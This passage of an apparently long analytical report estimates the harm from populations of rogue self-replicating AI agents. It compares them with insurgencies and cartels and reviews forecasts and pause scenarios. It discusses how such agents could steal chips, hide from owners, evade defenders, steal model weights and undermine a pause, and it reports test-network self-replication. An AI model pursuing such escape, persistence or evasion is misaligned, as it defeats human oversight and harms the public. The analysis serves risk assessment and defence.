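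An income of that size would be easy to overlook, because it is less than 1% of the losses Americans reported in 2025 and about 4% of the increase in those losses that year.

If each dollar earned costs other people $10, society loses $1.75 billion a year. At $100, it loses $17.5 billion. The right ratio depends on how the agents make their money:

| How the agents earn $175 million | Cost to others per dollar earned | Cost per year |
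|---|---|---|
| Lawful freelance work | Close to zero, since customers get something for their money | Small |
| Payment card fraud | About 5 | About $0.9 billion |
| Targeted scams and fake software | About 10 | $1.75 billion |
| Bulk spam, phishing and password guessing | About 100 | $17.5 billion |

The card fraud ratio comes from adding up estimates by Anderson and colleagues, including business lost because people fear fraud. They warn that many of their worldwide figures are rough extrapolations from British data.

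Ransomware doesn't fit neatly in the table. In the talk *Plus Ça Change*, Clayton (2019), who worked on both cybercrime studies, put ransomware income at $16 million for 2015 to 2017 and losses "several orders of magnitude higher". If losses were 1,000 times income, the population would earn $175 million a year and cost $175 billion. That cost is probably far too high, because criminals who earn that much have to collect large ransoms from companies that can pay, which lowers the damage per dollar earned.

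All these ratios are averages for an entire criminal industry. Email providers already run filters, so extra spam would probably cost less per dollar earned than existing spam does. But the cost would jump if agents forced everyone to buy a new kind of protection, and a few hundred agents might be enough to do that. The ratio also falls when criminals get better at their work. An agent that fools one person in a thousand instead of one in three million does less damage per dollar earned but much more damage per message.

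### If the agents steal their chips

Agents that steal computing power don't pay for it, so we can infer little about their income from how many there are, and that income may be tiny. Clayton estimated that malware secretly mining cryptocurrency made a total profit of $56 million between 2012 and 2019.

The ratio of security costs to criminals' income is not useful when that income is close to zero. Anderson and colleagues' worldwide estimates for antivirus software, patching, clean-up, companies' general defences and law enforcement total about $25 billion a year. Botnet owners earned at most 50 cents a year from each machine, or $25 million from 50 million machines. The ratio is 1,000 to 1, but it mostly reflects how little the owners earned, and the same defences also stop other crimes.

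Counting break-ins makes more sense. Suppose the agents hold 10,000 stolen chips. The owners lose about $175 million a year in computing that they pay for and can't use. If half of all intrusions end within 10 days, the median that Air and colleagues cite, the agents have to replace their whole stock about 25 times a year. With eight chips to a server, that means about 32,000 break-ins a year. If each one costs its victim $10,000 to investigate and repair, the total is another $320 million. At $100,000 each, it is $3.2 billion. Both repair costs are invented, but real ones would be easy to collect from companies that have had such break-ins.

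A rogue AI population running on stolen chips might do less damage than one that rents chips with money from spam, provided it did nothing except hide and spread. If it also committed the same crimes, the thefts would add to the damage.

### Costs that the loss figures leave out

Anderson and colleagues estimated that online card fraud cost $4.2 billion worldwide in 2010, while consumers and merchants who were afraid of fraud gave up about $30 billion in business. The $30 billion is one of their least certain figures, but fear plausibly costs more than theft. Agents that can write convincing messages in anyone's style could make people distrust emails, job applications, online reviews and calls from relatives. Honest people would bear much of the harm, even in exchanges that involved no agent.

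**Identity checks.** Email providers introduced CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to tell people from programs, to stop spammers opening accounts automatically. Spammers then paid people to solve them, and the price fell from nearly $10 per thousand in 2007 to $1 in 2009. Meanwhile, the puzzles became so hard that many real users struggled. Agents that pass as human would push websites towards asking for identity documents. As an illustration, if 250 million adults each did ten extra three-minute checks a year, they would lose 125 million hours, worth $2.5 billion at $20 an hour. The checks would also shut out people without documents and make it harder to speak anonymously.

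**Control over computers.** Reiley and Rao note that large companies can filter spam more cheaply, which helped a few providers dominate email. Anderson and colleagues say malware may push people towards locked-down devices, where the manufacturer decides what software can run. They think this could reduce innovation but can't estimate by how much.

**Surveillance.** Governments' reaction to a threat can cost more than the threat itself. Anderson and colleagues cite the attacks of 11 September 2001, which cost at most $500,000 to carry out. By 2008, the United States had spent over $3 trillion on defence and on the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. Anderson and colleagues think online fraud rarely provokes such a response because fraudsters try to go unnoticed. A rogue population would probably hide too, but uncontrolled AI may frighten people more than fraud does. To find hidden agents, a government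 could make internet providers inspect everyone's traffic, and it could use the same power against journalists or political opponents. If the population never died out, the government would always have a reason to keep that power.

Gulf News reports that Google could strengthen its defences against agents, but schools, hospitals and water systems can take years to patch their software. The FBI found that the most common kinds of ransomware hit manufacturing, healthcare and government facilities hardest. A hospital that has to spend more on security has less money for patients, and a postponed operation isn't counted as a financial loss.

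**Distress.** In 2025, 11,316 people under 20 told the FBI about sextortion, in which criminals threaten to publish a victim's intimate pictures. Their reported losses came to $1.3 million, or about $115 each, which doesn't reflect the harm they suffered. AI agents can run this crime day and night, so a population of them could severely harm young people while barely changing the loss figures.

### When a nuisance costs as much as a catastrophe

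The worldwide software outage of July 2024 gives a rough measure of how much a single event can cost. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled millions of Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals, banks and government offices. Parametrix, which insures against cloud outages, estimated that the outage cost Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft about $5.4 billion. The worldwide cost was higher, since the estimate covers only large American companies. But early estimates can be too high. Clayton notes that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC first put its losses from one malware attack at $255 million and later at $84 million.

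The population in the illustration would do as much damage as one $5.4 billion outage about every three years at a ratio of 10, or about three every year at a ratio of 100. Three a year would be a serious burden, even if people got used to it, but well below the hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. To do $200 billion of damage in a single year at a ratio of 100, the agents would have to earn $2 billion, enough to rent about 114,000 chips. At a ratio of 10, they would have to earn enough to rent 1.1 million chips, about 7% of the AI computing power running at the end of 2025, and a population that large would be hard to describe as a nuisance.

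Reports of Dario Amodei's warning about a swarm of agents put the damage on different sides of that threshold. Gulf News gives his figure as billions of dollars, while a Russian report gives hundreds of billions.

Yearly figures also understate the harm from a population that nobody can remove. Economists turn an endless yearly cost into one present sum by dividing it by a discount rate, which reflects how much less they value future money than money today. At a rate of 5%, losing $17.5 billion a year is equivalent to losing $350 billion at once, and at 3%, about $580 billion. For $1.75 billion a year, the equivalent is $35 billion to $58 billion. If delayed treatment killed 200 people a year, the death toll would pass 1,000 in just over five years without any event that looked like a disaster.

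It still makes sense to reserve the word "catastrophe" for single events and campaigns, because whether a population could threaten a state is a different question from how much it costs. But a government deciding how much to spend on preventing the first escape should use the present value of all future costs rather than the yearly cost. That total would be smaller if defences got cheaper with practice and larger if the agents' income grew with the economy.

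## Insurgencies and criminal organisations that grew into threats to states

Rebels and drug traffickers need to hide, find money and replace lost members faster than the authorities can remove them, and rogue agents would too. Their history gives some idea of how often a hunted group becomes powerful, and of what has to change before it does.

### How often small groups survive

Most rebel groups fail so early that few people hear of them. In *How Insurgency Begins*, the political scientist Janet Lewis searched for every rebel group that formed in Uganda after 1986 and found 16. The government destroyed 12 of them or drove them over the border before they had held a base in the country for more than a month or two. The other four became serious threats. The most notorious, the Lord's Resistance Army, fought in Uganda until the mid-2000s and abducted roughly 25,000 children.

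None of the four took power, but the starting date makes rebellion look less likely to succeed than it was. Uganda's president, Yoweri Museveni, seized power in 1986 with a rebel army that had started five years earlier with about 40 men and 27 rifles.

Lewis argues that new groups are so small and badly armed that even a weak state can destroy them once it learns who and where they are. Their survival therefore depends mostly on whether people nearby inform on them. At this stage it's hard to tell which groups will grow. The Lord's Resistance Army began with few weapons, tried to win people over with songs and friendly conversation, and looked much like the other 15 groups.

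Groups that get past this stage do much better. *How Insurgencies End* (Connable and Libicki, 2010), a RAND study, examined 89 insurgencies, nearly all of which had killed at least 1,000 people. Governments won 28, insurgents won 26, 19 had mixed outcomes such as a negotiated settlement, and 16 were ongoing. Insurgents won more than a third of the conflicts that had ended. If a quarter of new groups become a serious threat and a third of those win, about one new group in 12 wins. This is only a rough guide, because the two studies cover different countries and use different thresholds.

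Insurgents also didn't win just by surviving. The median insurgency went on for ten years. Governments won seven of the twelve completed insurgencies that lasted at least 20 years, and insurgents won three. A rogue AI population that survived for decades wouldn't necessarily be getting closer to taking power.

Most research on civil wars leaves out groups that failed early, because databases usually include a conflict only after a certain number of deaths. One widely used database lists just one of the 16 Ugandan groups, and a more detailed one lists seven. If those seven include all four groups that became a threat, 57% of the Ugandan groups in that database became a threat, compared with 25% of all 16. The more detailed database also includes only 32% of the 83 armed groups that Lewis found in central and eastern Africa between 1997 and 2015, according to a review of her book by PRIO, the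 Norwegian peace research institute that helps compile the database. Connable and Libicki acknowledge that leaving out small, early failures may skew their results too.

Famous cases have the same bias. Islamic State, the FARC and the Medellín cartel are well known because they grew, so their histories can show how growth happens but not how likely it is. The Basque group ETA, by contrast, lasted for decades without growing much.

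### The group that became Islamic State

Al-Qaeda in Iraq, which later became Islamic State, grew after the American invasion of 2003. In 2004 it shared control of the city of Fallujah with other insurgents, and it thrived in the western province of Anbar until early 2007. Then local tribes turned against it and formed militias. The United States recruited tens of thousands of young Sunni men into a paid militia and sent more troops, who set up outposts among the population. Al-Qaeda in Iraq lost Anbar within about a year.

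In June 2010, the American commander in Iraq said that 34 of the group's 42 top leaders had been captured or killed in 90 days. By rough estimates, it had about 1,000 fighters left. In a study published that year, Connable and Libicki judged that its first insurgency in Anbar had effectively ended. They noted in a footnote that many members who fled had settled in Mosul, Iraq's second-largest city, or in other areas north of Baghdad, and were still active there.

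Over the next four years, the Iraqi and Syrian states both became weaker. American troops left Iraq in December 2011. The government in Baghdad alienated many Sunnis, including militiamen who never got the jobs it had promised them. Civil war broke out in Syria, and the group sent fighters there, who gained recruits, weapons and eventually oil fields in areas the Iraqi army couldn't reach. The group also attacked prisons in Iraq, freeing about 500 inmates from Abu Ghraib in July 2013.

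In June 2014, perhaps 1,500 Islamic State fighters took Mosul in less than a week. On paper, the city's garrison had more than ten times as many soldiers and police. Iraq's prime minister later said the army had lost 2,300 Humvees there. By September, the CIA put the group's strength at between 20,000 and 31,500 fighters, so its numbers had doubled about every 10 to 12 months since 2010. At its peak, it ruled and taxed roughly ten million people. Local forces, with help from an international coalition, took its last territory in Syria in March 2019.

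It's hard to separate the effects of the Syrian war from those of Iraq's own politics because they happened at the same time, but the group caused neither. In 2010 it was close to defeat, and a forecast based only on its own strength would have missed its later growth.

### The FARC in Colombia

The Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC), a Marxist group that emerged in the 1960s, spent about its first 15 years in remote areas without seriously threatening the government. Connable and Libicki date its involvement in the drug trade to about 1981. The group taxed coca growers and traffickers, kidnapped people for ransom, and bought better weapons. Reported coca cultivation in Colombia more than quadrupled between 1993 and 2000.

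By then, the FARC could attack army bases and briefly hold a provincial capital. In 1998 the government withdrew its troops from an area the size of Switzerland to start peace talks, and the FARC ran the area until 2002. Its membership reached about 17,000 in 2001.

The United States then gave Colombia at least $4.9 billion in military support, and the Colombian army and police grew from 279,000 to 415,000. According to the Colombian government, the FARC had shrunk to 8,000 members by 2007, a net loss of about 12% a year. Experienced fighters also began to leave. The defence minister said in 2008 that deserters had served 15 to 20 years on average, up from only a few years a couple of years earlier.

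The government had reasons to exaggerate this success, but later events support its account. The FARC signed a peace agreement in 2016, and most of its fighters disarmed the following year. Some factions refused and are still involved in drug trafficking.

Drug money turned the FARC from a rural nuisance into a threat to the state over about 20 years. The government reversed most of that growth in less than ten years, once it had more money and a larger army. Both sides got some of their money from the United States, where many of the cocaine buyers lived.

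### The Medellín cartel

The Medellín cartel was an alliance of cocaine traffickers, including Pablo Escobar and the Ochoa brothers, that formed in the 1970s as American demand for the drug rose. It did not want to govern Colombia. Laws against cocaine kept ordinary companies out of the market, so the traffickers made enormous profits. In 1987, Forbes included Escobar in its first list of the world's billionaires.

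The cartel most feared extradition to the United States, where it couldn't easily bribe or threaten judges. In April 1984, gunmen working for the cartel murdered the justice minister, Rodrigo Lara Bonilla, who had pursued the traffickers, and the president responded by approving extraditions. The cartel's leaders fled to Panama for a while. In August 1989, assassins killed Luis Carlos Galán, the favourite to become the next president. That November, a bomb destroyed an airliner, killing all 107 people on board and three on the ground. In December, a truck bomb outside the headquarters of Colombia's security service killed dozens more.

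Colombia banned the extradition of its citizens in its 1991 constitution, and Escobar surrendered on the day the constitutional assembly approved the ban. He moved into a comfortable prison built for him and escaped a year later. Rival traffickers helped hunt him, and he died in a shootout with police in December 1993.

The Medellín cartel never had an army that could defeat Colombia's, but it forced a concession from the state by killing officials and bombing civilians. The cocaine trade outlived the cartel. The rival Cali cartel took over much of the business, and when the police dismantled that group in the mid-1990s, smaller traffickers and armed groups such as the FARC gained from the trade.

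### ETA, a group that stayed bounded

ETA wanted an independent Basque state in parts of Spain and France. It formed in 1959, began killing people in 1968, and murdered Spain's prime minister in 1973. In its deadliest year, 1980, it killed more than 90 people. It killed over 800 in total before it stopped its attacks in 2011, and it dissolved in 2018. Connable and Libicki left ETA out of their 89 cases because it had killed too few people, so their data lack one of the clearest examples of a group that did serious harm for decades without threatening to defeat the state.

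ETA had some of the advantages that helped other groups grow. Until the mid-1980s, its members could live across the border in south-western France with little interference. It extorted money from Basque businesses and kidnapped people for ransom. In 1999 it stole about eight tonnes of dynamite in Brittany.

In *Violent Politics* (2007), the historian William R. Polk gives two likely reasons why groups such as ETA and the Irish Republican Army don't progress to guerrilla warfare. Either they can't recruit because they fail to convince enough people that they deserve to lead, or they don't have enough space to manoeuvre. Both reasons fit ETA. Spain became a democracy and gave the Basque Country its own parliament, which made violence harder to justify, and in 1997 millions of people demonstrated after ETA murdered a local councillor. ETA also had less space to manoeuvre from the mid-1980s,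 when France began to arrest its members and hand them over.

### What the growing groups had in common

| | Islamic State | FARC | Medellín cartel | ETA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe haven | Parts of Syria | Remote countryside, and the zone the government left in 1998 | Supportive districts of Medellín | South-western France, until the mid-1980s |
| Steady foreign sponsor | No | No | No | No |
| Income | Extortion, oil and taxes | Drugs and ransoms | Cocaine | Extortion and ransoms, on a small scale |
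| Weakness of the state | Civil war in Syria, an unpopular government in Iraq | Little control outside the towns | Officials whom it could bribe or kill | Little, once democracy was established |
| Captured weapons | Huge stocks from Mosul | Some, from army bases | It could buy what it needed | Stolen explosives |

The three groups that grew all had a large new income and faced a state that couldn't enforce its laws in part of its territory. ETA had a safe haven and stolen explosives, but its income stayed small and its opponents grew stronger. These four cases suggest that being hard to eliminate isn't enough for a group to grow, though they can't prove that the conditions the three groups shared cause growth.

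None of these groups had a steady foreign sponsor. In Connable and Libicki's larger sample, insurgents with state support won about twice as often as they lost, and those whose sponsor withdrew completely lost about four times as often as they won. These figures are correlations, and governments may prefer to sponsor groups that already look likely to win. Still, none of the three groups that grew held on to its gains. A large criminal income may be enough to make a group a threat to the state, but lasting victory usually takes a government's help as well.

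### What would play these parts for software agents

**Safe havens.** Where a foreign state willingly sheltered the insurgents, they won 20 of the 32 conflicts that one side clearly won. Without any safe haven, they won 3 of 16. A neighbouring state sometimes has rebels on its territory only because it can't expel them, as *Trends in Outside Support for Insurgent Movements* (Byman, Chalk and colleagues, 2001) describes for Islamist rebels in Tajikistan. Connable and Libicki found that insurgents with this kind of haven did no better than average.

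For software agents, a willing host could be a country that ignores requests to shut down the servers they run on. An unwilling host could be an owner who doesn't know the agents are there, or a country without the police to find them. Most computers that agents could hijack today have unwilling hosts. The insurgency figures suggest that governments that choose to shelter agents are the greater concern, since they could provide electricity, chips and legal protection. But most of the world's AI chips are in countries whose governments would probably want to remove rogue agents, so a haven with few chips might let a population survive without helping it grow.

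**Sponsors.** A government might tolerate rogue agents that attack its rivals, especially if it could deny responsibility. But it would probably also want to control them, and agents under its control would not be a rogue population. Daniel Byman's RAND paper *Understanding Proto-Insurgencies* (2007) warns that outside states often try to control or weaken the groups they help.

Sponsors also sometimes withdraw their support. Yugoslavia closed its border to Greece's communist rebels in July 1949, after a political quarrel, and the rebels had lost the war by the end of the year. *Trends in Outside Support* says the loss of Syrian support played a major role in the collapse of the PKK, a Kurdish group that had fought Turkey from bases in Syria and Lebanon. A sponsor could shut down AI agents running on its own chips much more quickly, but the danger would last longer if the sponsor had already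 let them copy themselves to machines elsewhere.

For rogue agents, the nearest equivalent to cocaine would be something that people will pay a lot for and that lawful companies won't sell. Ransomware and fraud bring in money without selling anything, but agents could also sell hacking services or help with other crimes. Cocaine stayed profitable because it was hard to produce and deliver. Customers who want an AI without safeguards can download one for free, so agents would need to offer skills that published models don't have. Colombia's history also suggests that removing one criminal group can leave its customers to the next, which would be a reason to target the market as well as the agents.

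Some insurgencies became threats because the governments they fought were weak. In mid-1958, Fidel Castro had perhaps 300 full-time fighters against a Cuban army of 30,000 to 40,000. His forces won a few well-publicised battles, soldiers deserted in large numbers, and the government fell at the end of the year. In Afghanistan in 1992, a general changed sides with his entire militia, and the government lost its war soon afterwards. Many governments collapsed this way, and much faster than defeated insurgencies faded, so observers often noticed the danger late.

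The people who maintain firewalls can stop doing their jobs, much as soldiers can desert. A war or a financial crisis could leave companies without the staff to repair their systems. Automated defenders could fail together if they all used the same flawed model. In the worst case, AI models that guard networks could side with the rogue agents, which would resemble the Afghan defection.

Islamic State could drive a captured Humvee until it broke down, but a stolen data centre needs constant power, cooling and network access, which the owner or the electricity company can cut off. An owner can't take back stolen model weights, but they're useful only with chips to run them. AI agents that broke into a cloud provider might therefore gain more from copying its valuable data than from trying to hold on to its hardware.

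Rogue AI agents that need people to rent buildings, carry cash or repair servers would be vulnerable to informers, the problem that destroys most new rebel groups. Lewis argues that a few informers can be enough to end a young group. Each human partner would give the agents new abilities but could also go to the police. A population that operated entirely online would avoid this risk, but it would still leave traces that network operators and banks could report.

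### Where the comparison breaks down

The most worrying difference between these groups and rogue AI is speed. Islamic State took 10 to 12 months to double in size under very favourable conditions. In Palisade's simulator, which assumes an endless supply of undefended targets, the number of copies of an AI model doubles every 53 minutes. If real growth were a thousand times slower, the population would still double every 37 days, about nine times as fast as Islamic State. Colombia had years to reorganise its army after the FARC became dangerous. Defenders against rogue AI might have only months, but they could also react faster, because they can send a security update to millions of machines in a day.

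Agents also don't need to persuade anyone to join them. Byman lists four things that a small group has to do to become an insurgency:

- create an identity that matters politically;
- adopt a cause that is popular outside the group;
- defeat or absorb its rivals;
- find a sanctuary.

A population of agents could skip the first two, and might not need to defeat rival groups if there were enough vulnerable machines for all of them. So a failure to attract recruits, which helped keep ETA small, would not limit agents. But popular support also gave successful rebels people who would feed them, hide them and fight for land. Agents would have to buy that help or get it by deception, and their helpers might leave when the money ran out.

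Territory is the other large difference. Guerrillas with rifles and food can survive in a forest that no government controls. Software needs a powered computer, which somebody else nearly always owns. Even a large population of rogue AIs would mostly have to hide from the owners of its computers, because it couldn't hold the machines by force. It couldn't tax the people around it either, though it could blackmail them.

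Holding no territory also has an advantage, because it leaves an army with no fixed target. The Tamil Tigers, who fought for a separate state in Sri Lanka, won control of a semi-autonomous zone in 2002, and the Sri Lankan army had destroyed their forces by 2009. The Greek rebels also did worse once they tried to hold fixed positions. A scattered population of agents would offer no such target, but to train a frontier model it would need large, well-connected clusters, which would be as visible as a town held by rebels.

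Defenders would have some advantages that armies don't. If they captured one agent, they could run thousands of copies of it in a sealed laboratory to look for weaknesses that most of the other copies would probably share. Harsh measures would also help the other side less. Byman warns that governments can strengthen a small group by overreacting, and raids on villages have often produced new recruits. Wiping an infected server doesn't create more agents, though people could become less willing to cooperate if the authorities wiped their computers without warning.

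Killing leaders would be less useful against rogue AIs than against human groups, because agents with the same weights could replace one another. Those groups sometimes recover from the loss of their leaders too, as Islamic State did after 2010.

### Rare success and many attempts

The base rates are more reassuring about one group than about many. If each rogue population has a 2% chance of growing into a threat to a state, independent of the others, the chance that at least one of 35 populations does so is 1 − 0.98^35, or about 51%. For 100 populations, it is about 87%. Uganda had 16 rebel groups in about two decades, and each needed people willing to risk their lives. Rogue populations could be much more common, because starting one might take only a careless company or a criminal with a published model.

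The attempts wouldn't really be independent. Defenders would learn from early outbreaks and fix the flaws behind them, which would lower the chance for later ones, but better models would raise it. A weakness shared by many organisations could also help several populations at once, as the war in Syria helped many armed groups. The historical cases don't show which effect would be stronger, and the 2% figure is invented. Even if nearly every rogue population died out, someone would still need to estimate how many were likely to start.

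## Scenarios in which a rogue population makes other dangers worse

A rogue population that never became powerful could still make other dangers worse, for example by undermining a pause in AI development or by giving a government cover for a cyberattack. Nobody has seen this happen, so most of the discussion relies on hypothetical scenarios.

A written scenario describes one possible future, event by event. It can show whether a chain of causes makes sense, but not that the chain is likely. It also commits the author to dates and numbers that readers can check later. Adding detail makes a scenario feel more real but less probable, because every added event also has to happen for the scenario to come true.

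### The Rogue Replication Timeline

Ånestrand (2025), in *AI 2027 – Rogue Replication Timeline*, rewrote part of *AI 2027*, a scenario about the race to build superhuman AI. In Ånestrand's version, the first model that can replicate without human help appears in early 2026, and a similarly capable open-weight model follows about six months later. Some people run it carelessly. Others send copies out with cryptocurrency and instructions to spread. By November 2026 about 100,000 rogue instances are running, with these goals:

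- 70% try to make money, often for the people who launched them;
- 20% wage cyberwar and started out with government resources;
- 7% do other things, from helping people to spreading a message;
- 3% try to cause destruction.

In one scenario, moneymaking agents dominate the rogue population because they can pay for more copies of themselves. Destructive agents are rare because defenders go after them first, but agents from the other groups keep joining them. If they make up three per cent of a population of 100,000, there are 3,000 of them. Most of their attacks on power and water systems fail, but they also attack targets such as disaster relief, which have weaker defences because criminals usually ignore them.

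In Ånestrand's scenario, China steals Agent-2, the best model of a fictional American company, in February 2027, and the United States responds by using Agent-2 for autonomous cyberattacks. Some instances rent chips from cloud companies, and somebody at one of those companies copies the weights and sells access. Most rogue agents soon run on Agent-2, and the population reaches a million. A terrorist group uses a small cluster of Agent-2 instances to develop a new pathogen, which takes months because the laboratory work is slow. A pandemic begins in August 2027, and Ånestrand leaves open whether the terrorists or careless researchers caused it.

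The rogue agents in this story hardly improve themselves. Ånestrand agrees with the sceptics that such agents lack the computing power for anything beyond fine-tuning and better scaffolding. The agents become more dangerous because people build a better model and then lose control of it.

The route to the terrorists' pathogen has about seven steps: the open release, the growth to 100,000, the theft, the decision to use Agent-2 for cyberwar, the leak, the terrorists' access to the model, and their success in the laboratory. If each step had a 70% chance given the earlier ones, the whole sequence would have about an 8% chance. Terrorists could also get a capable model in some other way, so 8% isn't the overall chance of an AI-assisted pandemic.

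### What had happened by late 2026

| Step in the scenario | What people have observed |
|---|---|
| Early 2026: a model can replicate without help | Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, left a working copy of another model in 81% of runs against undefended targets |
| Mid-2026: an open-weight release starts the first wave | Open-weight models copied themselves in laboratories, but nobody has documented a wave |
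| 2026: people send out agents to make money | Criminals built the "Skynet" attack program, with no confirmed victims |
| November 2026: about 100,000 rogue instances | No documented population that sustains itself |

Ånestrand was roughly right about when the ability would appear and, as far as anyone knows, wrong about what would follow. A population of 100,000 would be hard to miss. Renting one cheap chip for each instance would cost about $0.9 billion a year. Renting two H100s for each would cost $4.4 billion to $7 billion a year and use more than 1% of the AI computing power that was running at the end of 2025. Either the real internet is much harder to survive on than the test networks, or few people have tried to release such agents. The second explanation is much less reassuring, and we can't yet tell from the record which is right.

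Cyberwar only partly fits this category. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) reports that in September Google and Anthropic described hackers, some working for governments, who used swarms of agents to automate attacks. Those agents served their operators, so they were not a rogue population. Many of Ånestrand's cyberwar agents might not count as one either, because a government that pays for its agents' chips can usually stop them.

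### Amodei's forecast

Amodei (2026) gave a much shorter timeline in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He said the attack on Hugging Face did little economic damage, but he worried about a more capable swarm with a similar level of misalignment, meaning goals that its developers didn't intend. Within 6 to 12 months, he wrote, such a swarm might be able to seize "the entire internet with a persistent botnet" and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Some news reports said only billions, but the essay's figure would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The essay came out on 12 September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow down* (2026), so the 6 to 12 months would end between March and September 2027.

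Amodei described what a swarm could do but gave no probability that one would do it. His forecast assumes that AI will keep improving at the faster pace he has seen since the summer, when models began to help much more with building their successors, and that the swarm's alignment won't improve along with its abilities. To persist, a botnet must also have hardware to run on after its developer notices it, and defenders must be unable to remove it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face met neither condition, since they ran on OpenAI's chips and lost their access within about two days.

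Several security specialists told Sabin they doubted the forecast. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify said taking over the whole internet would be nearly impossible because it consists of so many different networks and technologies, and asked what "take over" would mean in practice. Greg Notch of Expel, another security company, called the idea far-fetched and complained that such predictions leave out the steps between concept and reality.

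Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, made the most specific objection. An ordinary botnet costs almost nothing to run once it has hijacked its machines, but AI agents need a model and the chips to run it. The company behind a commercial model can cut them off, and agents using an open-weight model have to pay for computing power. Lee said this gives defenders a form of control they have never had over a botnet.

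The shortage of chips does constrain rogue agents, but less than Lee suggests, because agents can steal computing power. A few GPU machines could also direct many ordinary ones, as they did in the worm experiment by Guan and colleagues. The shortage therefore limits how much reasoning a swarm can do more than how many machines it can hijack.

Other specialists thought agents could do great damage without taking over the internet. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that agents would only have to compromise a few widely used software providers to have a global effect. A flaw in even one popular product can affect a very large number of people. Sabin describes how researchers at the company Calif used AI to help build a worm that could take over WeChat accounts and spread to their contacts without anyone clicking on anything.

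The CrowdStrike outage cost large American companies an estimated $5.4 billion, so it would take about 37 outages of that size to reach $200 billion. An attacker who destroyed data on purpose could do more damage per incident than a faulty update. Amodei's figure of hundreds of billions is therefore possible, but to cause a catastrophe of that size directly, the swarm would probably have to attack several shared providers in ways that victims can't quickly undo.

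### A pause that rogue agents ignore

Suppose governments decide that AI has become too dangerous and forbid companies to train more powerful models. If the companies obey but a rogue population keeps improving, governments would have to choose between letting it catch up with the companies' models and lifting the ban. The population could therefore undermine the ban even if it never became more capable than those models.

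In the 2024 exchange, Ngo answered that a world able to pause AI could also restrict rogue agents. The commenter who raised the problem agreed that self-replication wasn't a very compelling danger by itself, but thought that cutting off rogue agents completely might be considerably harder than slowing companies down. Human AI projects need employees, which makes them easier to find and shut down, and they are short of skilled labour, which rogue agents have plenty of. The commenter guessed that a serious attempt to slow AI down would be 20% less likely to work if powerful AIs were in the wild. If a slowdown would otherwise have a 50% chance of success, that means 40% if the guess is a proportion, or 30% if it is in percentage points.

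The commenter also noted that serious rogue AIs are probably more likely to exist where the overall risk from misaligned AI is high. If so, rogue populations are most likely to exist in the scenarios where a pause is most needed.

In the pause Barnett describes, governments would move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, ban training runs above a certain size, and restrict research that makes smaller runs more powerful. People could still run existing models. The plan relies on training needing thousands of chips, which are hard to hide. If a dangerous model escaped, governments would also have to watch the small clusters that could run it. Barnett cites a RAND report on extreme ways to stop an escaped model, such as shutting down the global internet or disabling electronics with electromagnetic pulses, and adds that even these might fail because some data centres have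 shielding.

The plan also shows which rogue agents would matter. Barnett lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI, and charts how each affects the others. In the chart, releasing a model that can speed up AI research worsens failures to restrict that research. The other 14 developments are unaffected by the release of a model that can only survive on its own. A population of rogue agents that are merely good at fraud would therefore do little to obstruct a pause.

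Even a rogue population of competent researchers would need a long time to catch up with a large developer. A population with 10,000 chips would need the equivalent of ten months to three years of the whole industry's progress in training methods to match a developer that had 300,000 chips and made no further progress. The population would progress more slowly than the industry does, because it would have far fewer chips for experiments and a pause would stop most of the published research it could borrow. If it took ten years to make as much progress as the industry makes in one, it would need 8 to 31 years to catch up.

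This is much longer than the delays industry leaders have proposed. Amodei hopes that a slowdown will gain a year or two, during which progress would continue. In a follow-up essay of 30 November, described in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, he suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors. He also wrote that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, but that a full pause was neither feasible nor desirable. The pause argument is stronger against a proposal by Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligent AI permanently.

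Rogue agents could reach the frontier faster by stealing model weights. Stolen weights stay ahead of published models for only four to seven months while the frontier keeps moving, but during a pause they would stay at the frontier for as long as the pause lasted. Barnett points out that nobody knows how to prove that every copy of a model has been deleted, so even a forbidden model might still exist somewhere for agents to steal. This version of the argument is more convincing than the one that relies on years of secret research, because the population would need only one successful break-in and enough chips to run the stolen model.

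If a pause bound only the leading companies, developers of open-weight models, who are a few months behind, could catch up, and rogue agents could install the resulting models. Everyone else could install them too, so the rogue population would add little to that danger.

Rogue agents could also damage a pause agreement by making countries suspect each other of cheating. Barnett argues that countries will accept a long pause only if each can verify that its rivals are complying. If inspectors found hidden chips training a model in China or the United States, the other country might not believe that rogue agents were responsible. Even a small population could cause this suspicion if it were capable enough to train a worrying model.

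The weakest step in the main argument is the claim that agents could do forbidden research on a useful scale while governments tracked chips and sent new ones only to monitored sites. A population would have to be both large and highly capable to do this. A pause may also never happen. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* reports that Amodei called a global agreement to pause "unlikely". Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Trump rejected even a slowdown and that China dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook".

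### Governments and terrorists as allies

Rogue AI agents might supply an armed group with programming skills or money that it lacks. The agents and the group would have to find each other, agree on a plan and keep it secret. The group would also have to gain something it couldn't get by running the same model itself, and this condition is the least likely to hold.

Armed groups already use ordinary AI products. Digital Trends' *Anthropic wants everyone to take a chill pill* cites a Washington Post report that militants in northern Yemen used Claude's coding tools to develop guidance software for rockets and missiles. Claude blocked many of their requests but not all. After a failed test, the militants came back for help finding the cause, but they didn't succeed in developing the weapons. Sabin reports that when Claude's safeguards stopped malicious users, some switched to open-weight models,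 so rogue agents would offer such people little they can't already find.

The blogger Noah Smith goes further in his introduction to Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* He thinks there is a substantial chance that AI-designed viruses will kill most people within a decade or two. But he thinks it may hardly matter whether individuals, cults or rogue agents release them, because people who want to destroy humanity already exist. If he's right, the danger comes from the model's abilities, and a rogue population would matter mainly if it helped to spread the model. A rogue population does this in Ånestrand's scenario, where Agent-2 leaks through the government's own cyberwar agents and the terrorists need only a small cluster of it.

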